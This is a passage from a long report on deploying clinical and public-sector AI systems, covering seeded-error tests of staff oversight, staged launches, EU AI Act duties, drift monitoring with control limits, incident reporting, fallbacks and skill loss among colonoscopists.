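Planting errors in live work is risky because a false score could reach a real patient's record. The safest way is to use invented or past patients whom the software marks invisibly and removes from every list as soon as the nurse has decided. Someone on duty needs a list of these cases. Staff should know that such cases exist, but not when they will appear, because they will stop trusting an employer who plants errors secretly once one of them finds out. The hospital also has to count how often staff reject correct outputs,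 and it can use the other 1,121 cases for this without adding any.

A limit of 5% is strict, because reviewers in many of the experiments missed more than half of the errors. Where an error is less serious, an organisation could settle for showing that staff miss fewer than 20%. This takes only 14 planted errors, provided staff miss none of them. The right limit depends on how many uncaught errors the organisation can accept. If the system errs in 2% of cases and staff miss at most 5% of those errors, no more than one case in 1,000 goes wrong unnoticed. A limit of 20% raises that to one in 250.

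### Conditions for launch

The system should launch only if every written condition is met. A strong result on one cannot make up for a failure on another, because even very well-trained ward staff are helpless when the system stops if they have no working fallback.

| Condition | Evidence that it holds | What is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation knows the local pattern of errors | Silent trial results for each large group of patients, and a one-page list of failures | The supplier's accuracy figure |
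| Staff and system have passed a joint test | Separate results for right, somewhat wrong and badly wrong outputs, above limits set beforehand | A rise in average accuracy |
| Staff have drilled the handoffs | Logged response times from ordinary shifts, including nights | A written procedure |
| The fallback works | A full shift without the system, on a day that staff did not choose | A paper form in a drawer |
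| A named person can refuse | Written authority to say no, and protection for using it | A committee that gives advice |

The last condition matters most when the others are nearly met. In every case that Morey and colleagues tested, the technology had performed impressively by itself, which put the organisation under considerable pressure to deploy it. By then, somebody has signed a contract and announced a date. The person who can refuse the launch should therefore not report to whoever sponsored the purchase, and should record the reasons for launching or refusing. In a hospital, this might be a senior nurse or doctor responsible for patient safety. That person needs to know the work well enough to interpret the joint test results and ask what happened to the patients in the bottom row.

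*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the power to do so. The paper is about staff who oversee a system, but a safety officer who can only delay a launch by a week is in the same position.

### From a few users to full use

Even a system that meets all five conditions should reach patients in stages, each with a rule for stopping. An invented plan for the sepsis alerts:

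| Stage | Users | Needed before the next stage | Stop and use the fallback if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five nurses on day shifts, with a colleague who checks every alert | 50 alerts | Three or more of the 50 get no response within 20 minutes |
| 2 | Everyone on one ward, including nights and weekends | 300 patients | The system contributes to serious harm, or alerts exceed ten a shift for three shifts running |
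| 3 | A quarter of the wards | 3,000 patients | Staff miss more seeded errors than the joint test allowed |
| 4 | The whole hospital | | Any of the earlier limits is passed |

How often a stopping rule is wrong depends on the numbers in it. If the true rate of unanswered alerts is 10%, the rule for the first stage would stop the launch 89% of the time. If the true rate is only 2%, which the hospital might accept, the rule would still stop the launch 8% of the time. A stricter rule would stop more launches, both bad and good.

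The early stages are too small to reveal rare harm. When nothing has gone wrong in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, so 300 patients without serious harm are compatible with a rate of 1%, and 3,000 with a rate of 0.1%. The first rule therefore counts unanswered alerts, which are common enough to show up within weeks. Somebody also has to read individual patients' records at this point, because the totals will contain too few events to be informative.

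Staff have to know who may stop the system and how. The simplest arrangement is that anyone in charge of a shift can switch it off, but only the named person can switch it back on. If stopping it requires a meeting, ward staff who lose trust in the system at night will have to keep it running until morning.

If the hospital draws lots to decide the order in which wards start using the system, it can fairly compare the early wards with the later ones to see whether patients do better with the alerts. Letting the keenest wards go first would make it impossible to separate the effect of the system from the effect of keen staff.

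### The case for launching early

All this takes months, and critics of long preparation make the serious argument that if a system prevents harm, every month of testing lets that harm continue. Existing practice has its own problems, including tired doctors, missed infections and long queues, and it doesn't have to pass a joint test to stay in use.

Evidence suggests that the benefits can be large. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) studied 9,938 patients at one academic hospital in 2021 and 2022. An intervention built around a model that predicts deterioration was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in the share of patients who needed a rapid response team, went into intensive care or had a cardiac or respiratory arrest. If the effect is real, a delay would mean about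 100 more emergencies for every 1,000 similar patients.

The study was not a randomised trial, covered a single hospital, and used a combined outcome that counted a call to the response team as much as an arrest. It also tested the model together with what staff did about its output. It therefore supports the claim that delay is harmful, but only for a hospital whose staff know how to respond to that output.

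The other half of the argument is that people learn things from using a system that they cannot learn from testing it. Morey and colleagues, who want more testing, accept that no test before launch covers the variety of real work. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a review of AI in nursing, cites a finding that whether decision-support tools helped patients depended more on ease of use and fit with the work than on the algorithm's accuracy. Accurate tools that disrupted the work or added to alert fatigue brought no benefit. A hospital can discover some of these problems in a simulation, but nurses develop workarounds only when they have to use the system in their daily work.

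A staged launch teaches staff most of what a full launch would and exposes fewer people to a mistake. For example, five nurses on one ward will discover within days if an alert arrives during the medication round. Whether the slower start is worth it depends on how likely a serious hidden fault is.

Suppose a sound system would prevent two deaths a month in full use. A staged launch covers 10% of patients in the first month, 30% in the second and 80% in the third, so it prevents 2.4 deaths in that time, compared with six for an immediate launch. A system with a hidden fault would instead cause ten deaths a month. In full use, nobody traces them to the system for three months, and 30 people die. In the staged launch, the colleague who checks every alert finds the fault after a month, when it has caused one death. With *q* as the chance of such a fault, the two plans are equally good when

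*(6 − 2.4) × (1 − q) = (30 − 1) × q*

*q = 3.6 ÷ 32.6 = 11%*

The staged launch saves more lives if *q* is above 11%, and the immediate launch does if it is below. This threshold rises only to about 12% if the staged launch takes two months to find the fault. It would change a great deal if the fault were milder or the benefit larger.

By this test, supporters of early launch are right when a fault is unlikely, when its harm is small and easy to undo, as with a tool that sorts letters, or when the current service is so bad that almost anything would improve it. Their case is weaker for a system that nobody has tried locally, since a file format alone made the kidney model in Toronto no better than guessing. Testing also lowers *q*, so a hospital that has done its silent trial and joint test properly can justifiably move through the stages faster.

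### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed duties on training and oversight, but most of them do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, with effect from 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Act calls the supplier a provider and the organisation that uses the system a deployer. As of December 2026, its three most relevant articles stand like this:

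| Article | Who has the duty | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support the AI literacy of staff | February 2025, in its present wording since July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Follow the instructions for use and assign capable people to oversight | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

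The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing claims for public benefits. The later one applies to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. Parliament and the Council moved the dates because the technical standards and the national authorities were late.

The amendment also weakened Article 4, which had required employers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Employers now have to support its development, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level for anyone. A general online course could plausibly satisfy that requirement, even if it didn't cover the product staff use.

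Article 14 goes further, requiring the provider to enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect unexpected performance and "remain aware" of automation bias, according to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Awareness is a modest aim, because students in the flight simulator experiments who had learned about the bias followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many events that the monitor failed to announce.

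Article 26 comes closest to setting conditions for launch. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the people a deployer assigns to oversight must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that has a nurse approve 60 outputs an hour would struggle to argue that she has that support. But neither Article 26 nor Article 14 requires anybody to test staff and system together. Morey and colleagues likewise object that Article 14 and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute, call for oversight without examining how a system changes the overseer's judgement.

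If a high-risk system was on the market before the date the Act sets for it, the Act will cover it only after its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A buyer that wants these protections sooner has to write them into the contract.

Since July, deployers have been allowed to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, if no other data would do and they follow strict safeguards. This helps with local testing. For example, a benefits office that previously could not check whether its fraud score wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than others now has a legal basis for doing so, but is not required to.

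In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies a year to put minimum practices in place for "high-impact" AI, defined as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, operator training and human oversight. Agencies must stop using systems that do not comply, though their chief AI officers can grant waivers. The memorandum does not bind private hospitals or local police.

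The English NHS standard DCB0160 is older and applies to health software with or without AI. An organisation that deploys such software must have a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician, keep a hazard log, and write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. This comes closer than the AI Act to requiring a named person to sign off on the launch. A hospital can include the results of its joint test in the safety case.

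Ireland took a softer approach in July 2026, when HIQA, its health and social care quality authority, published the country's first national guidance on the safe use of AI in those services. The guidance aims to build good practice and creates no new legal duties. It treats clear lines of accountability as the foundation and says services must find a technology safe and trustworthy before they use it. The consultation draft, HIQA's *Draft National Guidance for the Responsible and Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was more specific in places. It called for everyone to know their role in decisions to introduce, deploy, monitor and retire a tool, and for each service to provide training on the particular product alongside a national programme. It also noted that a hospital that develops its own medical software takes on the legal duties of a provider and a manufacturer.

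### Whether oversight rules make things worse

Some critics think that rules of this kind can do harm. Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in a 2022 paper. He argued that people cannot provide the oversight most of these policies require, because they fail to spot bad outputs and often override good ones, and that the policies therefore give false assurance. An agency can adopt a flawed or contested tool and answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and that official takes the blame when something goes wrong.

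Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. He did not conclude that agencies should automate everything. Practitioners share part of his complaint. "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea," one says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*.

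Defenders of oversight accept much of this. Gaube and colleagues agree that overseers can miss errors, add their own and create an illusion of control, and that in some situations oversight may not be humanly possible. They argue that oversight does not arise by itself, so an organisation has to assign it to particular people, train them and build the role into its structure. They define oversight as a deliberate activity that is effective only as far as it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

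They also spread the work over several layers. With software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, for example, a radiologist corrects a report on one patient while there is still time to act. A senior radiologist audits many decisions, and a clinical safety officer monitors whether the software is getting worse. A compliance officer can order the supplier to retrain it. If the radiologist misses an error, someone in another layer may still catch it, and the people in those layers can see patterns that don't show up in a single case.

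This only partly answers Green's objection. More layers help if the reviewers in each layer see different evidence. If the senior radiologist audits from the same screen, with the software's answer already on it, they may repeat the first layer's mistakes, as the second crew member did in the flight simulator. Gaube and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand when oversight works, and their framework has not yet been tested.

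The two sides partly agree, because both make the value of oversight depend on evidence. A joint test can provide that evidence for one tool in one place. For example, a benefits office could plant 59 wrong refusals among the cases its caseworkers review. If they approve 30 of them, Green is right about that office, and it should not tell a court or a claimant that human review makes the tool safe. If they catch all 59, the office has evidence to defend its use of the tool, which few of the policies Green examined would have required it to produce.

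## Watching the system after launch and working without it

A joint test and a staged launch measure how staff and system perform over a few months. Performance can change afterwards even if nobody touches the software. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists several causes, including changes in patients, clinical practice, devices, coding and the other systems that supply the data. Staff also get used to the system, and new colleagues arrive who have never worked without it. A hospital therefore has to keep measuring both staff and system, and keep the ability to do the work by hand.

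### What to measure

It takes time to find out whether the system's predictions came true. According to *Validation is not enough*, a hospital that uses Epic's sepsis model waits days or weeks to learn who had sepsis, because somebody has to code or read the records first. It learns about transfers to intensive care within hours or days, but those depend partly on its own admission policy. While the hospital waits, a broken data feed could distort every patient's score. It can detect many such faults sooner by monitoring missing inputs, delays, alert rates and how quickly staff respond, none of which require knowing patient outcomes.

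| Measure | When the hospital has it | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs missing or late | Same day | A broken feed, new equipment or a new recording habit |
| Share of patients with an alert | Same day | Sicker patients, a data fault or an unannounced update |
| Calibration, and errors in each group of patients | Days to weeks | The link between the inputs and the illness has changed |
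| Share of outputs that staff override | Same day | The system has changed, or the staff have |
| Time spent on each review | Same day | Heavier workload, or less checking |
| Seeded errors caught | As soon as staff review them | Staff are checking more or less well |

The hospital should break these figures down by ward, device and type of patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system can stay accurate overall while it gets worse in one hospital or on one generation of equipment. An average can also hide a task that the system never did well. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a voice-based monitoring system that completed 94% of its questions about patients' daily activities but fewer than 10% of those about treatment.

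Software that drafts notes from a recorded consultation produces no alerts to count, so doctors need another way to monitor it. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that they write their own brief version of one note in 20 before looking at the draft. Comparing the two can reveal what the software tends to leave out. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would write one such note daily, which would also keep them in practice at writing notes.

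### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

In the spring of 2020, the patients in US hospitals changed within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts that Epic's first sepsis model generated in four health systems before and after each system's first COVID-19 case. They used an alert threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

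| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the fifth, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Nurses went from getting about one alert for every 11 patients to one for every five.

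This is large-scale dataset shift, and its cause was mostly outside the software. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the healthier patients stayed at home, but that can explain only part of the rise. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients, not 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than before or ill in a different way.

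The table also shows why a hospital should track the share of patients with an alert as well as the number of alerts. In the week that began seven days after the first case, the hospitals had no more alerts than usual because they had fewer patients, but the share of patients with an alert was already higher than in any earlier week.

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported getting too many. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct. More than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in that first wave went to intensive care or died. But many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, so a correct alert about a patient with a virus could still start the wrong treatment. The share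 of patients with alerts generally rose at larger hospitals, while the change varied at smaller ones, so a hospital could not have judged its own situation from the average.

### Telling a real change from chance

Most changes are less obvious than the one in 2020. Monthly figures move up and down anyway, and checking every movement would keep a manager busy all year, so the hospital needs a rule for when to investigate. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* mentions a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose AUROC averaged about 0.70 over 19 weeks but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 across the four quarters of that period.

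A control limit marks how far a figure is likely to stray by chance. With an expected rate *p* and *n* cases, the usual limits are three standard deviations either side:

*limits = p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)*

Suppose staff review 500 outputs a month and normally override 8% of them. The limits are 0.08 ± 3√(0.08 × 0.92/500), or about 4.4% to 11.6%, so 22 to 58 overrides in a month is unremarkable. If staff override only 15, or 3%, somebody should find out why.

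The fall could be good news, because a better system gives staff less to correct. It could also mean that they have stopped checking. The override rate cannot distinguish the two, but seeded cases can. If staff override only wrong outputs, and seeded errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, then

*system's error rate = override rate ÷ share of seeded errors caught*

| | Overrides | Seeded errors caught | System's error rate | Errors that get through |
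|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual month | 8% | 16 of 20 | 10% | 2% |
| The system has improved | 3% | 16 of 20 | 3.75% | 0.75% |
| Staff have stopped checking | 3% | 6 of 20 | 10% | 7% |

The last two rows have the same override rate, but more than nine times as many errors get through in the bottom row. Twenty seeded errors are enough to distinguish 16 catches from six, though a fall from 16 to 13 could easily be chance. A drop in the median review time from 90 seconds to 20 would also give the hospital a strong hint before the next seeded case appears. The manager should also ask whether anything has made overriding harder, such as a new screen that requires a written reason.

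Control limits are slow to detect small changes. If the true override rate drops from 8% to 5%, a month of 500 cases will fall below the lower limit only about a quarter of the time. A common additional rule is to investigate when eight months in a row are all above or all below the expected rate, which would happen by chance in about one in 128 sets of eight. In a unit with 50 cases a month, the lower limit is below zero, so even a month with no overrides would not cross it. At an expected rate of 8%, a unit needs at least 104 cases before a fall can register, so small units may have to combine several months.

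False signals also add up. Three-standard-deviation limits produce one in roughly every 370 checks. A hospital that checks 20 measures every week makes 1,040 checks a year and should expect about three false signals, which is manageable. A hospital that tracked 200 measures would get one about every two weeks, and the staff monitoring the system might start ignoring its alarms.

### Outcomes after staff have acted

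Once staff act on a prediction, the outcome no longer shows whether the prediction was right. Suppose a system flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without help, and misses 10 others who would. Nurses respond to the alerts and prevent 12 of the 30 deteriorations.

| | If nobody acted | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 30 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
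| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 10 | 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 18% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 64% |

The system has worked as the hospital intended, but its measured performance has got worse. If the supplier then retrains it on these records, the 12 rescued patients count as false alarms, and the new version will tend to give similar patients lower scores. The same distortion affects calibration. The error can also go the other way if an alert leads staff to take actions that then count as evidence of sepsis, as can happen under the Sepsis-3 definition.

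The hospital could withhold alerts for a few randomly chosen patients and compare their outcomes with everyone else's. This would be the most reliable way to measure the alerts' effect, but it is hard to justify when staff believe that the alerts save lives. A less drastic method is to compare patients just below and just above the alert threshold. If alerts start at a score of 14, patients who score 13 are nearly as ill as those who score 14 but don't get an alert, so a difference in outcomes between the two groups is mostly due to the alert. This method needs many patients and can't measure the effect on those with very high scores.

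Doctors can also read a sample of records, with the score hidden, and judge whether each patient needed help at the time. Their judgement is less exact than an outcome, but they can still make it when later treatment has prevented the outcome. For retraining, the supplier needs to know which patients had an alert and what staff did next, so the hospital should store both from the first day.

### How much monitoring hospitals do

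Published evidence on monitoring is limited. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, found 39 sources, of which a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third were simulations. The one guideline it found gave little help with choosing measures or statistical methods. Most sources used common metrics such as AUROC and sensitivity but gave little justification for choosing them.

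Two 2026 reviews led by El Arab and Mustafa suggest that this has not changed much. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* examined 25 earlier reviews, which consistently recommended monitoring after launch but showed little agreement on which measures to use, what level should trigger action or what the action should be. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* included 18 original studies. Only some of these followed a system in live use, and the direct evidence came mainly from rich countries and leaned towards radiology. The review did not systematically search suppliers' documents, regulators' databases or hospitals' internal reports, so it probably missed some monitoring that is not reported in journals.

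*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises another review, which covered 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch, although nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing. The title overstates this finding, because a hospital may have had oversight that the study didn't mention. But if the researchers had considered continuing oversight an important part of the project, at least one of the 12 studies would probably have described it.

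Hospitals report more activity than these reviews found. According to 2024 survey figures reported by Healthcare Dive, 79% did some evaluation or monitoring after launch. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites 58.1% for the same year and adds that most of those hospitals had no continuous check for drift. The 79% may refer only to the 71% of hospitals that used predictive AI, in which case it comes to about 56% of all hospitals, close to the second figure.

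*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), published by the AI Now Institute, an advocacy body critical of AI companies, describes the same arrangements from nurses' point of view. It opens with a fictional nurse's night shift that combines the experiences of several real nurses. She had asked not to work that night, but all week she could find nobody able to override the scheduling software. She corrects AI-written summaries and orders, takes instructions from a remote nurse whose name she never learns, and uses at least eight kinds of AI before morning. Wells and Park argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

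The account of the nurses is a composite drawn from focus groups, so it cannot show how common any of this is. But a hospital can easily check the details. A manager can ask the night staff who can override each system and time how long they take to find that person. If the software stores each correction with the original text, the hospital also gets a running list of errors that staff are already finding.

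### Writing an incident report

Ordinary incident forms record what happened to the patient and who was there. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, advises hospitals to consider adding categories for AI, and to train risk managers to recognise how a system might have contributed to harm or hidden its source. A hospital also has to define what counts as an AI-related safety event, set up a way to report and investigate these events, and let frontline staff flag outputs that worry them.

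A useful definition of an incident covers any output that was wrong, late, missing or misread, whether or not it harmed anyone. Missing outputs need special attention because staff have nothing to report when the system produces no output. A hospital can look for them by checking the system's scores after every serious case of the condition it is meant to flag, including cases where nobody mentioned the software.

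*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends recording the system and its version, the relevant input and output, and the clinician's interpretation when the output materially affected care. The aim is to let someone reconstruct the event, without asking staff to write defensive notes about everything. An invented report on a late diagnosis of sepsis might contain the following:

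| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and settings | Version 2.3, alert threshold 14 |
| Data fault | The laboratory link failed, so the 6:10 am blood count reached the system at 9:40 |
| Output | A score of 8 from 7:00 to 9:30, and no alert |
| What the nurse saw | A green "8" on the ward list, with nothing to mark the blood count as missing |
| What the nurse did, and why | Noticed a fast pulse at 7:20, found the score reassuring and planned to return at 10:00 |
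| Handoff | The night nurse had described the patient as low risk and had not mentioned the overdue result |
| How it ended | A doctor on her round recognised sepsis at 9:50 |

A conventional form might have recorded this only as "delay in escalating a deteriorating patient", and the hospital would have sent the nurse on a training course. The full version points to the laboratory link, a display that showed missing data in a reassuring colour, and a shift change at which staff passed on the score without mentioning its weakness. Fixing these problems would protect later patients.

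Much of this disappears unless software saves it automatically. Epic's first model produced a new score every 15 minutes, so an investigator who opens the record the next day may see a score that the nurse never saw. How the screen displayed the information matters as much as the information itself. At Kenwood High School, an investigator could not have learned from a log of the messages sent that zooming in on a phone could hide the cancellation.

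Incident reports show what kinds of failure occur, but not how often. A ward with many reports may simply have staff who notice errors and feel safe reporting them. The hospital should use the reports to choose new seeded cases and add to its list of failures, but it should estimate frequency from random samples.

### When the supplier changes the system

An update can invalidate months of local testing. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends a new assessment, in proportion to the change, whenever the version, device, data source, population or workflow changes. It also advises the hospital to keep its own record of which version is running, since the supplier's record may not show what reached a particular ward.

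A change to the wording of an alert requires a test with staff, because wording affects what they do, but it doesn't require a new silent trial. A retrained model needs a new silent trial, a new threshold and a new list of failures. When a laboratory analyser is replaced, the hospital needs to check the inputs, then run a trial if the values have moved. After any of these changes, the hospital has to recalculate its control limits, because the old ones were based on the system before the change.

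Comparing two versions takes less work than testing one from the beginning. The hospital runs the new version silently on live cases while staff continue to use the old one, then reviews the cases where the two disagree. Suppose they give the same answer for 960 of 1,000 patients. For the other 40, the new version is right in 28 cases and the old one in 12. The new version makes 16 fewer errors, and staff need to read only 40 records to find this out. But it also gets 12 cases wrong that the old version got right, and nobody on the ward has seen this kind of error before. The next training session should cover these cases before the switch.

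Suppliers of language models sometimes change them without telling anyone. A hospital can save 50 test cases, run them every morning and compare the answers with earlier ones. Answers vary a little even when the model hasn't changed, so the hospital first has to measure how much they vary on an ordinary day. If unusually many answers differ, the hospital has reason to call the supplier before staff rely on the system again. The contract should also let the hospital return to the previous version. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* includes this ability among the conditions for any update.

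### Switching the system off

Switching off a system because its decisions are wrong leaves staff with far more work than a short outage does. Suppose a benefits office decides 1,000 claims a day, 880 by software and 120 by staff. If the software is down for five days, 4,400 claims build up, and the software can clear them within hours when it returns. If the office has switched it off because its decisions were wrong, staff have to decide those claims themselves while another 1,000 arrive every day, and at 120 a day they would never catch up.

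The office therefore needs rules for working with less capacity. It might pay small claims provisionally and check them later, which would deal with 700 claims a day, and borrow ten trained people who can each decide 12 a day. Its own staff can decide another 120, so the backlog would grow by 60 claims a day instead of 880. The rules should also put people with no other income first. The office has to arrange all of this before the system fails, especially the trained people, who are the hardest part to arrange at short notice.

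The office must also review the decisions made before the fault was noticed. If the fault began 20 working days earlier, the software made 17,600 decisions in that time. With a stored record of versions and inputs, the office may be able to narrow these to a few hundred claims with the same faulty field. Otherwise it has to recheck them all or accept that some people will never learn that their refusal was a mistake.

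Rehearsals often uncover problems that a written plan misses. When a sepsis system is off, nurses who are used to alerts may take the silence to mean that no patient has signs of sepsis. The ward list should carry a large notice that scores are off and that staff must check every patient by hand. The rehearsal should also include software that depends on the system, such as a bed-planning tool that keeps using yesterday's scores. Afterwards, the hospital should record how long it took to start manual checks on every ward and which staff had never done them.

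The hospital should write its rules for withdrawal in advance, with a named person responsible for each response:

| Event | First response | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of scores are missing on any ward | The nurse in charge switches alerts off there and starts manual checks | The feed works, and a day of records gives plausible scores |
| The share of patients with an alert doubles within two weeks | The safety officer has a sample of alerts reviewed within a day and decides whether to pause them | The cause is clear, and staff can handle the alerts |
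| Staff miss more seeded errors than the limit allows | Managers reduce the number of reviews per person | Staff pass a new test under ordinary conditions |
| The system contributes to serious harm | Anyone in charge of a shift switches it off | A repair has passed the local tests |
| A year passes without a measurable benefit | The hospital plans to retire the system | None |

The last rule is easy to neglect, because few people object to a system that does no visible harm. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, describes an endoscopy unit at Stanford that spent three months trying software for detecting growths in the bowel. Doctors found precancerous growths in 40.1% of examinations with the software and 41.8% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the unit did not continue using it. The trial's end date made that decision much easier, because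 nobody had yet come to depend on the software.

### Whether staff keep their skills

A fallback also depends on people who can still do the work. AHRQ notes that pilots lost manual skills after autopilots turned them into supervisors, and that aviation responded with redesign and training. The best-known medical evidence is a 2025 study of four colonoscopy centres in Poland by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and afterwards they used it on some dates and not on others.

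The study compared only examinations done without the software, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
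| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Examinations that found cancer | 6 | 8 |

The fall of six percentage points has a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The drop in adenomas per examination could be due to chance, and doctors found as many advanced growths as before.

The study was observational, so something other than the software may have caused the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, and that busier doctors may search less carefully. Other changes to the departments at the same time could have had a similar effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds the season and changes in the mix of patients as possible causes. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent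 looking as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects what they find.

Women made up 62% of patients in the first period and 55% in the second. Doctors find adenomas more often in men, so this change should have raised the detection rate, which makes the drop harder to dismiss. After adjustment for sex, age and other differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the second period.

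Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits. In an experiment with recorded examinations, people's eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on, which fits this explanation. Patients examined without the software are worse off either way, but a doctor might recover a habit after a week of unassisted work, whereas a lost skill requires retraining.

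A later Norwegian trial gives some support to the idea of a habit. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
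|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed. But the trial differed from the Polish study, in which doctors kept switching between assisted and unassisted work. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may last only while doctors are using the software and fade after its removal. Their result for experienced doctors is compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so it doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning throughout the trial, which could hide a loss, and three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted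 detection held steady after the software was introduced, though doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss there too.

Even a real loss need not make the software a bad purchase. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. If the software adds eight points when it is on, and its use costs six points when it is off, a centre comes out ahead as long as

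*8 × share with AI > 6 × share without AI*

which means using it in more than 43% of examinations. The two figures come from different patients, and Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that some of the eight points are the same loss in disguise, because doctors in the trials' unassisted groups may have been using AI at other times. The centre also remains exposed on the day the software fails, when every examination is unassisted.

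A centre can check whether its doctors' unassisted detection rate has fallen by turning the software off on randomly chosen days and recording what they find. It would need about 820 unassisted examinations from before the software was introduced and 820 from after to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. Individual doctors are much harder to assess this way. The Polish doctors averaged 34 examinations each in the second period, which gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points on any one doctor's rate. A centre will learn more about individuals by having every doctor review a set of recorded examinations with known growths, without the software, once or twice a year.
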